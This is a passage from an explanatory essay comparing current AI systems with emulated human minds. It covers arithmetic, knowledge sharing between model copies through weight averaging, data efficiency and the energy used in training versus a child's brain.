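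The same signals appeared in text with no obvious connection to sums, such as a reference to volume 36 of a scientific journal, where the model had to predict the year of publication. This seems to support Hofstadter's guess that a thinking program would have a concept of number full of associations, and not just an adding circuit.

Most people can't reliably multiply even three-digit numbers in their heads, so ChatGPT's 55 percent may already have been better than the average person could do without a pencil. Later models are much better at arithmetic, even without a calculator. Yuntian Deng, one of Bai's co-authors, reported in early 2025 that OpenAI's o3-mini could usually multiply numbers of up to about 13 digits. It writes out its reasoning before it answers, as a person might on paper. Its accuracy came from training, on the same general kind of hardware that its less accurate predecessors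 used.

A model with tools doesn't have this problem. It writes a short program, and an ordinary processor calculates the product exactly, however many digits it has. The model then benefits from the chip's accurate arithmetic, but only in the way a person with a calculator does.

### What causes each advantage

The table sorts the main advantages of current systems by their most likely cause. "Scale" means the size of a model and the amount of computation used to train it.

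| Superhuman ability | Main cause | Would an emulated person share it? |
|---|---|---|
| Reading and writing very quickly | Hardware speed | Yes, if the computer has speed to spare |
| Working as thousands of identical copies | Exact copying | Yes |
| Combining what many copies learn | Exact copying, plus a suitable training method | Not without further engineering |
| Knowing something about almost every subject | Training data | No |
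| Repeating a long list after one reading | Exact storage, plus a design that can look back at every word | No |
| Solving hard problems in many areas of mathematics | Scale and training data, with help from tools | No |
| Learning a new game in few actions | Probably scale, though nobody has isolated the cause | Perhaps partly, with more time to plan |
| Exact arithmetic with long numbers | Connected tools | Only with the same tools |
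| Finding today's news in seconds | Connected tools | Only with the same tools |

The causes overlap, and a defender of the argument from hardware could object that most of them depend on speed. Llama 3, for example, was trained on 15 trillion tokens of text, or roughly 11 trillion words. A person who read 250 words a minute without sleeping would need about 85,000 years to read them all. Only fast machines can learn from that much text in a few months.

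Fast hardware helps explain how today's systems came to exist, but it would give an emulated person only the opportunity to read, and she would still have to acquire the knowledge. Running at 1,000 times real time, she could read the same text as a language model in 85 calendar years, but she would experience 85,000 years and forget most of what she read. A language model can absorb the text because its designers built it to learn from text at that pace.

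Current AI systems are therefore good evidence that digital minds, if these systems count as minds, can be superhuman in some respects, but poor evidence that they must be. None of these systems copies a brain. Companies build them to be as useful as possible, so they have no reason to limit a model's knowledge of geography to that of an average adult. Building more systems that beat people at mathematics would not settle whether somebody could build one that matched a person exactly.

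### What one copy learns, all can learn

Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, thinks the greatest advantage of digital minds is that identical copies can share what they learn. Suppose a company runs several copies of one neural network and gives each a different part of the internet to read. Each copy works out how every one of its weights should change to improve its predictions. The copies then average their proposed changes, and all of them apply the result:

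new weight = old weight − η × (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_N) ÷ N

Here g₁ to g_N are the results from the N copies, each showing how strongly and in which direction changing that weight affects that copy's error, and η sets the size of the step. After the update, the copies are identical again, and each has learned from the text that every copy read. Developers routinely train large models this way.

Copies of an AI model can share what they learn by exchanging weights because each weight plays the same role in every copy. Two people's brains have different neurons and connections, so a list of the synaptic strengths in one would be useless to the other. People have to put what they know into words instead, and Hinton estimates that a sentence carries only about 100 bits of information.

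If a copy of the largest Llama 3.1 model sends a 16-bit number for each of its weights, a single exchange contains

405 billion × 16 ≈ 6.5 trillion bits

or as much as 65 billion sentences. Somebody who spoke one sentence every three seconds, day and night, would need about 6,000 years to say them all. A network link that carries 400 billion bits a second can send the same amount in 16 seconds.

The comparison exaggerates the difference, because the number of bits sent doesn't measure how much is learned. Most of those numbers are tiny or repeat what other copies have already found, and researchers have compressed such exchanges several hundredfold with little harm to training. A sentence can also convey far more than 100 bits' worth to someone who knows the subject. For example, "The bridge is closed" may change a driver's plan for the day. Even after 600-fold compression, one exchange would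 take a person ten years to speak, and training a model involves a great many exchanges.

AI models are already copied on a large scale. In September 2026, Anthropic reported about 30,000 agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) running at once, presumably including many copies of the same few models. But agents don't normally update their weights while they work. If one finds a better way to fix a program, the others learn about it only if it writes the method down where they can read it, or if the company trains the next model on the record. Written notes are a quick way to share methods, but people can use them too.

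It is uncertain whether emulated people could share knowledge as Hinton describes. Two copies of one person start with the same synapses, so their weights match at first. But if one copy then learns French and the other learns chess, averaging their weights may erase part of what each learned. For example, if learning French strengthens a synapse by 2 units and learning chess weakens it by 2, the average change is zero. Neural networks in training largely avoid this by averaging after every small step and by working towards a common goal. Researchers have had some success in merging language models that trained separately from the same starting point, so a similar method might work for emulated people. It would still take research, and a person's memories may also involve new connections that the other copy doesn't have.

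### Learning from fewer words and less energy

People still need far less text than machines do to learn a language. Since 2023, researchers in a contest called BabyLM have trained models on no more than 100 million words, the most that a 12-year-old is likely to have encountered. The best entries do well on tests of grammar, but none can hold a conversation as a 12-year-old can.

The AI researcher Yann LeCun argues that counting words gives the wrong impression, because children also learn by looking. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. At roughly 2 megabytes a second from the eyes, that comes to

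16,000 × 3,600 × 2 million ≈ 10^14 bytes

which is at least as much data as a large language model's training text. LeCun is probably right that sight teaches children a lot about the physical world. It can't account for most of their skill with language, though, since blind children learn to talk nearly as well as sighted ones. Evolution may have done some of the work in advance by giving babies brains that are ready to learn a language.

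An accurate emulation of a person would keep this advantage, and could learn a second language from a few textbooks and some conversation. A machine of the current kind that is superhuman in other respects can therefore be worse than a child at learning from what it reads. ARC-AGI-3 suggests that the gap is narrower in short puzzle games, but Astra had already trained on far more text than any person could read before it played them.

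People also need much less energy to learn. At 20 watts, a child's brain uses about 2,100 kilowatt-hours in 12 years. Meta reported that training the largest Llama 3.1 model took 30.8 million hours of computing time on chips that draw up to 700 watts each, or about 21.6 million kilowatt-hours. That is roughly 10,000 times as much as the child's brain used.

Copying the model changes this comparison, because Meta had to train it only once, whereas every child has to learn to read separately. Divided among 30,000 copies, the training energy comes to 720 kilowatt-hours each, about a third of what the child's brain used. That figure leaves out the energy the copies use when they run.
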